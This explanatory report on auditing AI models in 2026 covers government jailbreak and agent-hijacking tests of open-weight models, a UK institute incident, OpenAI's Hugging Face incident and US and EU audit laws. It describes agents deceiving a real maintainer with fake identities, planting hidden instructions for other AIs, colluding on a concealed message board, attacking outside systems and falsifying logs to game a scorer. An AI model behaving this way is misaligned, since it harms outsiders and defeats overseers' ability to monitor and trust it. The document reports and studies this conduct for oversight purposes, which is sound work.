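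Companies that build products on a model can run similar checks before they adopt an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block any new version that fails the company's safety or performance standards until someone reviews it. Such a gate works only while the provider still offers the old version. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports that in 2023 OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months.

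## What outside bodies found: CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and METR

Customers can usually test a private model only with the provider's filters on, and they cannot see how the provider uses the model internally. Government institutes and invited investigators sometimes get more access. Since 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese open-weight models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI with some of their filters off. In the same period, METR has read OpenAI's internal records of an attack by OpenAI's own agents.

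### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, which is part of the US Department of Commerce, to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI could evaluate models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without an invitation because anyone can download their weights.

In September 2025, CAISI reported on three of these models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, but CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could use the models for harmful purposes.

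One such attack is agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as hiding instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, an assistant sorting a user's email might obey a message telling it to forward the user's passwords. Researchers can test for this safely with imitation tools. In earlier tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, messaging and banking software.

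R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but agents running on it were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the US models with 8%.

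The jailbreak result is easier to interpret than the hijacking result because CAISI's announcement gives only a ratio for hijacking. A factor of 12 could mean 1% against 12% or 5% against 60%, and a company choosing a model for its email assistant would need to know which.

CAISI warned application developers and consumers about these weaknesses, but its announcement does not mention any correction by DeepSeek. By then, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

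The evaluation also had a political purpose. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in the announcement that it showed American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, argued in a blog post that the White House had built the conclusion into CAISI's instructions by telling it to look for risks in "adversary" systems, but accepted that the security findings matter if the methods were sound. The instructions could influence which faults CAISI looked for and how officials presented them, but they would not make a model obey a malicious email. Other researchers can download the same weights and try the public attacks, but they cannot repeat CAISI's private tests.

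### CAISI's evaluations in 2026

CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. DeepSeek's own results showed the model matching US models that were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some with non-public questions, so selective reporting and training on the questions are unlikely to explain the lower score.

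To combine the benchmarks, CAISI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question. It assumed that a model answers correctly with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the function used earlier for preferences. On the published scale, every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were 3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

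CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the model resists hijacking and jailbreaks better than R1-0528 did. An iterative audit would have repeated the earlier security tests on the new model. The cost comparison shows why old results need updating. In 2025, CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in 2026, V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest US model on five of seven benchmarks.

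CAISI did test security in its next evaluation of a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment appeared in July, a few weeks after Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model's weights. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hijacking or safeguards.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 31 public hijacking attacks | None succeeded |
| Hijacking attacks adapted to the model | Withstood more attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than private US models |
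| 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 long tasks that involved developing a cyberattack | Never refused |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more often than US models, but less often than other Chinese models |

The two cyber results suggest that GLM-5.2 refuses requests that sound malicious but helps with similar work when the wording is neutral. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the refusal rate precisely. With no refusals in ten, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

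CAISI's comparison with US models on the security and safeguard tests does not show how much of the gap comes from the models' training and how much from the US companies' filters. CAISI used the public versions of the US models, including any filters their developers had added, but ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without extra filters. CAISI reasoned that a company running the downloaded weights on its own servers would get no filters either, and the comparison is fair for such a company. CAISI did not test the online services of Z.ai or DeepSeek, and it warns that results there could differ.

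### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own servers, but Z.ai cannot withdraw GLM-5.2 because everyone who downloads the weights has a complete copy that works without any connection to Z.ai. Even if Z.ai and every download site deleted the file, existing copies would still run, and their owners could pass them on. A corrected version would protect only the people who chose to install it.

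The developer of an open-weight model cannot log its use centrally. OpenAI could count cases of calculator hacking in ChatGPT because the conversations pass through its servers. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it sent its prompts to servers it controlled, so the developer, Z.ai, had no record of them. Someone planning a crime could do the same. Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers can log their own traffic, but not the use of private copies.

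People can also alter their copies. CAISI mentions "abliteration", a way of removing a model's tendency to refuse, and says users can circumvent the safeguards of a self-hosted open-weight model however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. CAISI did not test any altered copies, so its refusal tests measure only how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts.

When anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards, its abilities matter more than its refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was available to download about four months later.

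Published weights make audits easier to repeat. A provider can change a private model at any time, but a downloaded file stays the same, so another team can run the same test on it years later. The result still applies only to unmodified copies and to attacks known when the test was run.

### The UK institute's runs in July 2026

AISI tests leading models for dangerous abilities, often with privileged access from their developers. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and was running them without the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests.

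On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had acted outside the scope of the test 19 times, in 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
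| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. One left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and material it left behind.

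The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of harm. Scientific American notes that the agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes, the isolated environments they ran in. They did not need to, because AISI had given them internet access.

### What the runs show about the models and about the products

The runs show that at least two current models can deceive or attack real people to complete a task without being told to. AISI says it had never before seen this so clearly in the real world. The test itself is part of the explanation, because some prompts contained an error that made the challenge appear impossible within the rules, and the agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

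AISI can't be sure when the agents understood that their targets were real. Mistaking the maintainer for part of the simulation would show poor judgment, but it would be worse if an agent knew he was real. The evidence so far is mixed. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, citing AISI's technical paper, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes held back from more extensive hacking.

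These counts are too weak to support a reliable estimate of the rate. Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 35% if the runs were independent. They were not, because later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. AISI also explains that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, and that most came from one agent's sustained activity. The five other models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs between them, but their combined rate could still be almost 7%.

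The figures are even weaker evidence about the products that customers buy. AISI states that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it tested, and that it knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. A cyber classifier might have stopped the malicious code, but it is less certain that it would have stopped the fake identities and the pressure on the maintainer, because those messages need not contain anything technical. AISI could test this by repeating the challenge in a sealed network with the classifiers on. Even if Mythos 5 then completed 43 runs without such behaviour, the upper bound on the rate would be about 7%, which is too high to be reassuring for a product with millions of users.

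AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI said it would restrict internet access during tests, monitor agents as they run, check that every task has a permitted solution, and search its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Because it was investigating its own test, it also planned an independent review by METR. AISI's general security monitoring had detected the problem only on the fourth day of the activity. Outside testers can therefore create the kind of risk they are meant to measure, so they need to be monitored too.

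### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Earlier that month, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

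The evaluation was ExploitGym, a public benchmark in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

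About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber classifiers off. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what customers encounter. It is useful for outside monitoring mainly because the records include the agents' written reasoning and their messages to each other. A tester who examines one conversation at a time would miss a group of agents dividing an attack among themselves.

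The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. On their first visit they had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and later supplied a much fuller set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check the new set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages, and a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. Other auditors who depend on a developer to select the evidence could use the same check.

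### What the records showed about motive

The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the benchmark's tasks are impossible to solve with the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the hidden text without breaking in. They kept going because they had read the paper and assumed in their reasoning that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the answer.

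Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to deceive that check. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the calculated text alone would have earned full marks.

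The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack joined it anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks" but kept using its unauthorised access. A handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, but none did. A copy of the investigation on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

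These conclusions rest on what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its behaviour. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material because there was so much of it. Sol made mistakes, including reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may therefore be too charitable to the agents. They saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

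In at least 96 transcripts, agents also falsified the log to show a different action from the one they took. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer. The investigators might have missed more skilful falsification. Anyone who monitors agents through logs needs to store those logs where the agents can't alter them.

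### The limits of METR's inquiry

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions covered the models and instructions involved, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of the benchmark. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies would succeed. They also left out unsanctioned message boards that OpenAI's agents had used in training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

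OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when making some editorial decisions, but they stand by their findings.

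They consider the inquiry an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong post called the inquiry's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, by law if necessary. METR had earlier called for broader inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR estimated that this could take weeks or months.

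On 26 June, before the attack, agents gained administrator access to the internal service, where they were already leaving each other messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on closing the security hole and, on 6 July, switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages. It allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. By the next evening, new agents had set up another message board. OpenAI had removed the old messages but not their cause, since agents still had impossible tasks and a shared service through which to ask for help.

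After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, which nobody could do with every copy of an open-weight model. But Wijk and colleagues could not question the model or test how it would behave under other conditions.

### Reproducing the incident with public models

In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the behaviour without OpenAI's model. They divided the incident into four steps: an agent leaves files in a shared service where it should not, asks other agents for help, shares a way around the security controls, and uses what others have shared to reach an outside system. They built a simplified environment for each step and, where filters allowed, ran each of nine public models in it 64 times.

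The rates differed greatly between steps. Attempts to reach outside systems were very common, but requests for help were rare in every model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tried to get around the security controls in all 64 runs of the first step and left files behind in seven. It questioned whether such hacking was acceptable in only two runs, and went ahead both times. In 47 runs, however, it objected in its reasoning to making up data, so it could have done well on a test that measured only honesty.

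Rates also changed from one version to the next. In the third step, GLM-5.2's reasoning mentioned other agents 2% of the time, even when there were obvious signs of them. Its successor, GLM-5.3, mentioned them 92% of the time and often went on to share what it had found. Slocum and colleagues expect this behavior to become more common as developers train models to work in groups. In the second step, adding a sentence to the system prompt that said the model had been trained to collaborate made requests for help much more frequent. An iterative audit could track changes between versions, but only if its tests included other agents.

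Slocum and colleagues then automated the search with an investigator agent built on Petri. They gave the agent a general description of each behaviour and had it invent scenarios to elicit that behaviour from GLM-5.2. It succeeded for all four, but eliciting the request for help took far more attempts than the others and used most of the compute.

The rarer a behaviour is, the more attempts it takes to elicit. For an 80% chance of at least one success, a behaviour with a hypothetical rate of one in ten attempts needs about 15 attempts, and one with a hypothetical rate of one in a thousand needs about 1,600. The researchers reduced the computation needed by running attempts in batches and having another agent review each batch and suggest new ideas for the next. For the request for help, this method cut the computation needed for an 80% chance of success by a factor of 2.2. At that ratio,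 1,600 attempts would fall to about 730.

The reproduction shows that the elements of the incident were not unique to OpenAI's research model, but it doesn't show how likely they are to occur together. Each run had one real agent and a program that imitated the others. In the second step, the researchers also planted notes suggesting that other agents had solved similar tasks. The models often suspected they were being tested. In some runs they found and read the scoring code, and the researchers excluded those runs. In the reproduction's fourth step, the agents looked for an answer key, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in the original incident cared more about the scoring system.

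Slocum and colleagues searched for four behaviours that they had learned about from the incident. Without that knowledge, more computation would not have helped auditors know what to look for. Slocum and colleagues point out that standard alignment tests do not measure most of these behaviours, and that some seem minor on their own. A request for help from another agent, for example, would hardly have alarmed an auditor in June 2026.

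The companies' cyber filters also prevented Slocum and colleagues from consistently using the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol was unusable in the third and fourth steps for this reason. This is some evidence that the public version is harder to misuse than the one in OpenAI's evaluation, but it also means that ordinary outsiders cannot test the model without its filters. Wijk and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used Sol to analyse the transcripts, until OpenAI gave them a version without cyber classifiers. Hugging Face had no such arrangement during the attack. When filters prevented it from analysing its own logs with the leading US models, it used GLM-5.2.

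## Who may inspect a released model, and what must be reported

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai because the weights were public, but METR could read OpenAI's records only because OpenAI agreed. Laws in the European Union and three US states oblige developers to disclose some information. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from January 2028.

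### Which models and companies the laws cover

All four laws single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. The AI Act applies its strictest duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which it presumes to pose "systemic risk". The three states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies with a model above the threshold and more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

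Many models in everyday use are well below these thresholds. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token. For the smaller Olmo 3, with seven billion weights and up to 5.9 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5.9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations,

about one fortieth of the EU threshold and one four-hundredth of the states'. The healthcare assistants that Nghiem and colleagues retrained were of similar size, so a clinic could use one without anyone owing a report under the states' frontier laws. California's legislators foresaw part of this problem. The text of SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

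The state laws resemble each other because New York and Illinois borrowed from California. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature then rewrote the act along the lines of California's SB 53, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

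| Law | Models covered | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside examination | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The Commission may evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No audit required | $1 million per violation |
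| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | No audit required | $1 million, perhaps $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois act | Over 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Annual independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Summaries of the New York penalty differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation. BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill, written before the bill passed, gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

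Either fine would be small for a leading developer. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU maximum would be $300 million, while a first fine in Illinois could not exceed $1 million, or 0.01% of turnover. The Illinois act requires both large developers and smaller companies with a frontier model to report incidents, but it sets a fine only for large developers that fail to do so.

Only public authorities can seek these penalties. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the Illinois and New York acts expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. California's law does not expressly rule them out, and it lets employees sue employers who retaliate against them for raising safety concerns.

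### Monitoring and evaluators under the EU rules

Under the AI Act, the developer of a model above the EU threshold must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this. A developer that does not sign it must show in some other way that it meets the same duties.

Signatories of the Code agree to monitor their models after release. To help with this, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Slocum and colleagues lacked such access when filters kept them from using GPT-5.6 Sol in half of their experiments. The developer decides which applicants qualify for access but must publish its criteria. Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one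 already shown to be safe or they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

The Code also requires someone to check whether the company's risk management works and to report the results to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that this person need not be an outsider. They favour an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, perhaps with outside specialists. Such a team could see confidential material that a company would hesitate to show anyone else, but its members would still depend on the company for their jobs.

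The Commission has broader powers than any of the three states. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would have limited effect on an open-weight model like GLM-5.2.

### When an update requires a new report

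In Illinois, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments in the report and describe how far outside evaluators took part. California has a similar duty, which applies before a developer releases or modifies a frontier model, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*

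The Illinois act does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to require a report. A developer could reasonably conclude that an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic does not qualify, since it changed the model's tone and had no obvious connection to catastrophic risk. Changes to a system prompt or the serving software are even less likely to qualify. An outsider who detected such a change with a black-box test would have no right under the act to an explanation.

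### What the Illinois audit examines

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that covers the developer's safety framework, transparency reports and public statements about risk. In the framework, the developer describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail but does not have to test the model. An audit could therefore confirm that a developer followed its framework without establishing whether the framework keeps the model safe.

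This limited scope makes an annual cycle easier to defend. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of a model's behaviour, of the technical systems around it, and of the company's governance. Findings about governance last longer than findings about behaviour, which become outdated quickly because models and jailbreaks change. They also cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days. At that rate, a company would release about three models between annual audits, so if an auditor did test a model in January, that model would probably be outdated by summer.

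The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The act does not mention model weights, production traffic or interviews with staff, so auditors and developers may disagree about whether these are necessary. The developer can require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. These restrictions protect trade secrets and security, but they make it harder for auditors to compare evidence from one year to the next.

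Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a redacted version and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, so readers can see, for example, whether the auditor relied entirely on documents. Officials may ask to see the report, but the act lets the company redact their copy too. The company must keep the complete version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

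### California's rules for auditors

California does not require audits of frontier developers, but it has begun to regulate auditors. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, directs a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. The law does not require any developer to hire one, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

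Earlier versions of the bill gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. Under the first, certification by an approved body would have been a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. Under a later one, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Either rule could also have led developers to look for the most lenient certifier. In the final text, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not settle it. This gives companies less reason to hire an auditor at all, and less reason to look for a lenient one.

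AB 1405, a second bill from the same session, deals with auditors' conduct. It would create a public register and, from 2029, bar anyone not on it from carrying out audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. The text published by CalMatters includes these rules:

- Auditors may not examine work that they designed or carried out themselves.
- Anyone who had a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months may not take part in its audit.
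- Auditors may not seek a job with the company while the audit is under way.
- Each audit report must list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in evidence or access.
- Auditors must keep the supporting evidence for at least ten years.

An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months after the audit before taking a job with the company. Under the later text, an auditor could accept an offer the day after finishing, so the prospect of a job could still influence the findings.

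The rule about gaps in access would be useful in inquiries like METR's. Wijk and colleagues voluntarily disclosed that OpenAI had at first given them only a selection of the relevant transcripts. A registered auditor would have to disclose such a gap, but only to the audited company, because AB 1405 does not require publication. Anyone could report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which could remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to respond.

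### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. SB 813 has a similar rule on fees and allows payment at market rates.

These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but not from hiring a different auditor the following year. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. The first year's payment is safe, but the auditor can see that a critical report could cost it $8 million in later fees, even if the developer never makes a threat.

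A state could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor itself. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its act, and it could use a similar fee to pay auditors it selects. New York will also charge developers for a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which will enforce the RAISE Act and publish an annual report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Officials would need enough expertise to choose well, and developers might be less forthcoming with auditors they had not picked. The Commission's power to appoint experts is the closest existing arrangement, but it applies to particular investigations rather than regular audits.

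### What counts as an incident

The Illinois act defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

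A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without supervision, or a model escaping control. California's definition is nearly the same.

Few of the failures described so far would meet it. The sycophantic GPT-4o was not outside OpenAI's control and posed no risk on that scale. In AISI's tests, a Mythos 5 agent created fake identities to deceive the maintainer of a software project, but the fourth category covers only deception of the developer. It is less clear whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. OpenAI's agents falsified logs to deceive a scoring system during an evaluation that was not designed to provoke deception. Whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack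 depends on whether this deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and the act lets the developer judge that first.

The EU definition is broader and includes serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The harm may result indirectly from the AI system's behaviour. If a European user went to hospital after a chatbot encouraged a delusion, the developer would at least have to consider whether the model had contributed.

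The public may learn little about the incidents that developers report to Illinois. These reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, though the state will publish anonymised, combined information once a year, with the first report due by January 2029. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. If the developer has recognised the risk, these summaries could alert officials to problems with unreleased models, like the one OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

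### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026, an incident involving OpenAI occurred at a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

The next table shows what each deadline would have required if the law had been in force and had covered the incident. The deadlines generally run from when the developer learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. The table therefore gives the earliest and latest dates consistent with OpenAI learning of the incident in August.

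| Deadline | If OpenAI learned on 1 August | If OpenAI learned on 31 August | A report on 10 September would have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours: imminent danger (California, Illinois) | 2 August | 1 September | 9 to 39 days late |
| 2 days: critical infrastructure disrupted (EU Code) | 3 August | 2 September | 8 to 38 days late |
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 4 August | 3 September | 7 to 37 days late |
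| 5 days: serious cybersecurity breach (EU Code) | 6 August | 5 September | 5 to 35 days late |
| 15 days (California; EU Code for serious harm to health or property) | 16 August | 15 September | Between 5 days early and 25 days late |

A report on 10 September would have met California's deadline if OpenAI had learned of the incident on or after 26 August. It would have missed the 72-hour deadline even if OpenAI had learned of the incident as late as 31 August.

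The state laws may not have required a report. New York's act was not yet in force. Under the definition that California and Illinois share, the incident would count only if it caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. It is also unclear whether the EU rules apply, because any harm would have occurred in Australia.

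A developer could also meet every deadline in the table without informing the government of an affected country. Developers report to state officials in the US and to the Commission's AI Office in the EU. The Illinois act lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments.

OpenAI learned of the incident only after 44 to 74 of the 84 days had passed, so even an immediate report would have reached Australia at least six weeks late. No reporting deadline would have covered that period. A short deadline also gives developers no reason to look for incidents, since those that monitor their agents poorly learn of fewer incidents and have less to report. New York and Illinois narrow this gap slightly by starting the countdown when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, before it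 has confirmed what happened. A duty to monitor, like the one in the EU Code, addresses the gap more directly.

### Embedded evaluators

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. To let others verify a slowdown, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. OpenAI made a similar promise the same month.

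Evaluators embedded in a company all year could examine each version before and after release, while an annual auditor would see only some of them. Embedded evaluators could also search the records themselves, and with a risk team's access they might have found the transcripts missing from METR's first set without asking for them. They could also talk to staff, which Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers more important than documents. He told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none.

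Chiodo nevertheless called Amodei's idea "extremely naive". Evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff may come to see them as friends and hesitate to criticise their work. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called this a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating evaluators between companies, or having colleagues outside the company review their findings, might reduce the problem, but rotated evaluators would need time to learn each company's systems.

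Anthropic would keep the right to redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects political and commercial interests to influence what companies remove. The Illinois act also allows redactions, but it requires the company to describe and justify each one in the published version as far as it safely can. Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt the same rule and let the evaluators state publicly whether they agreed with each redaction.

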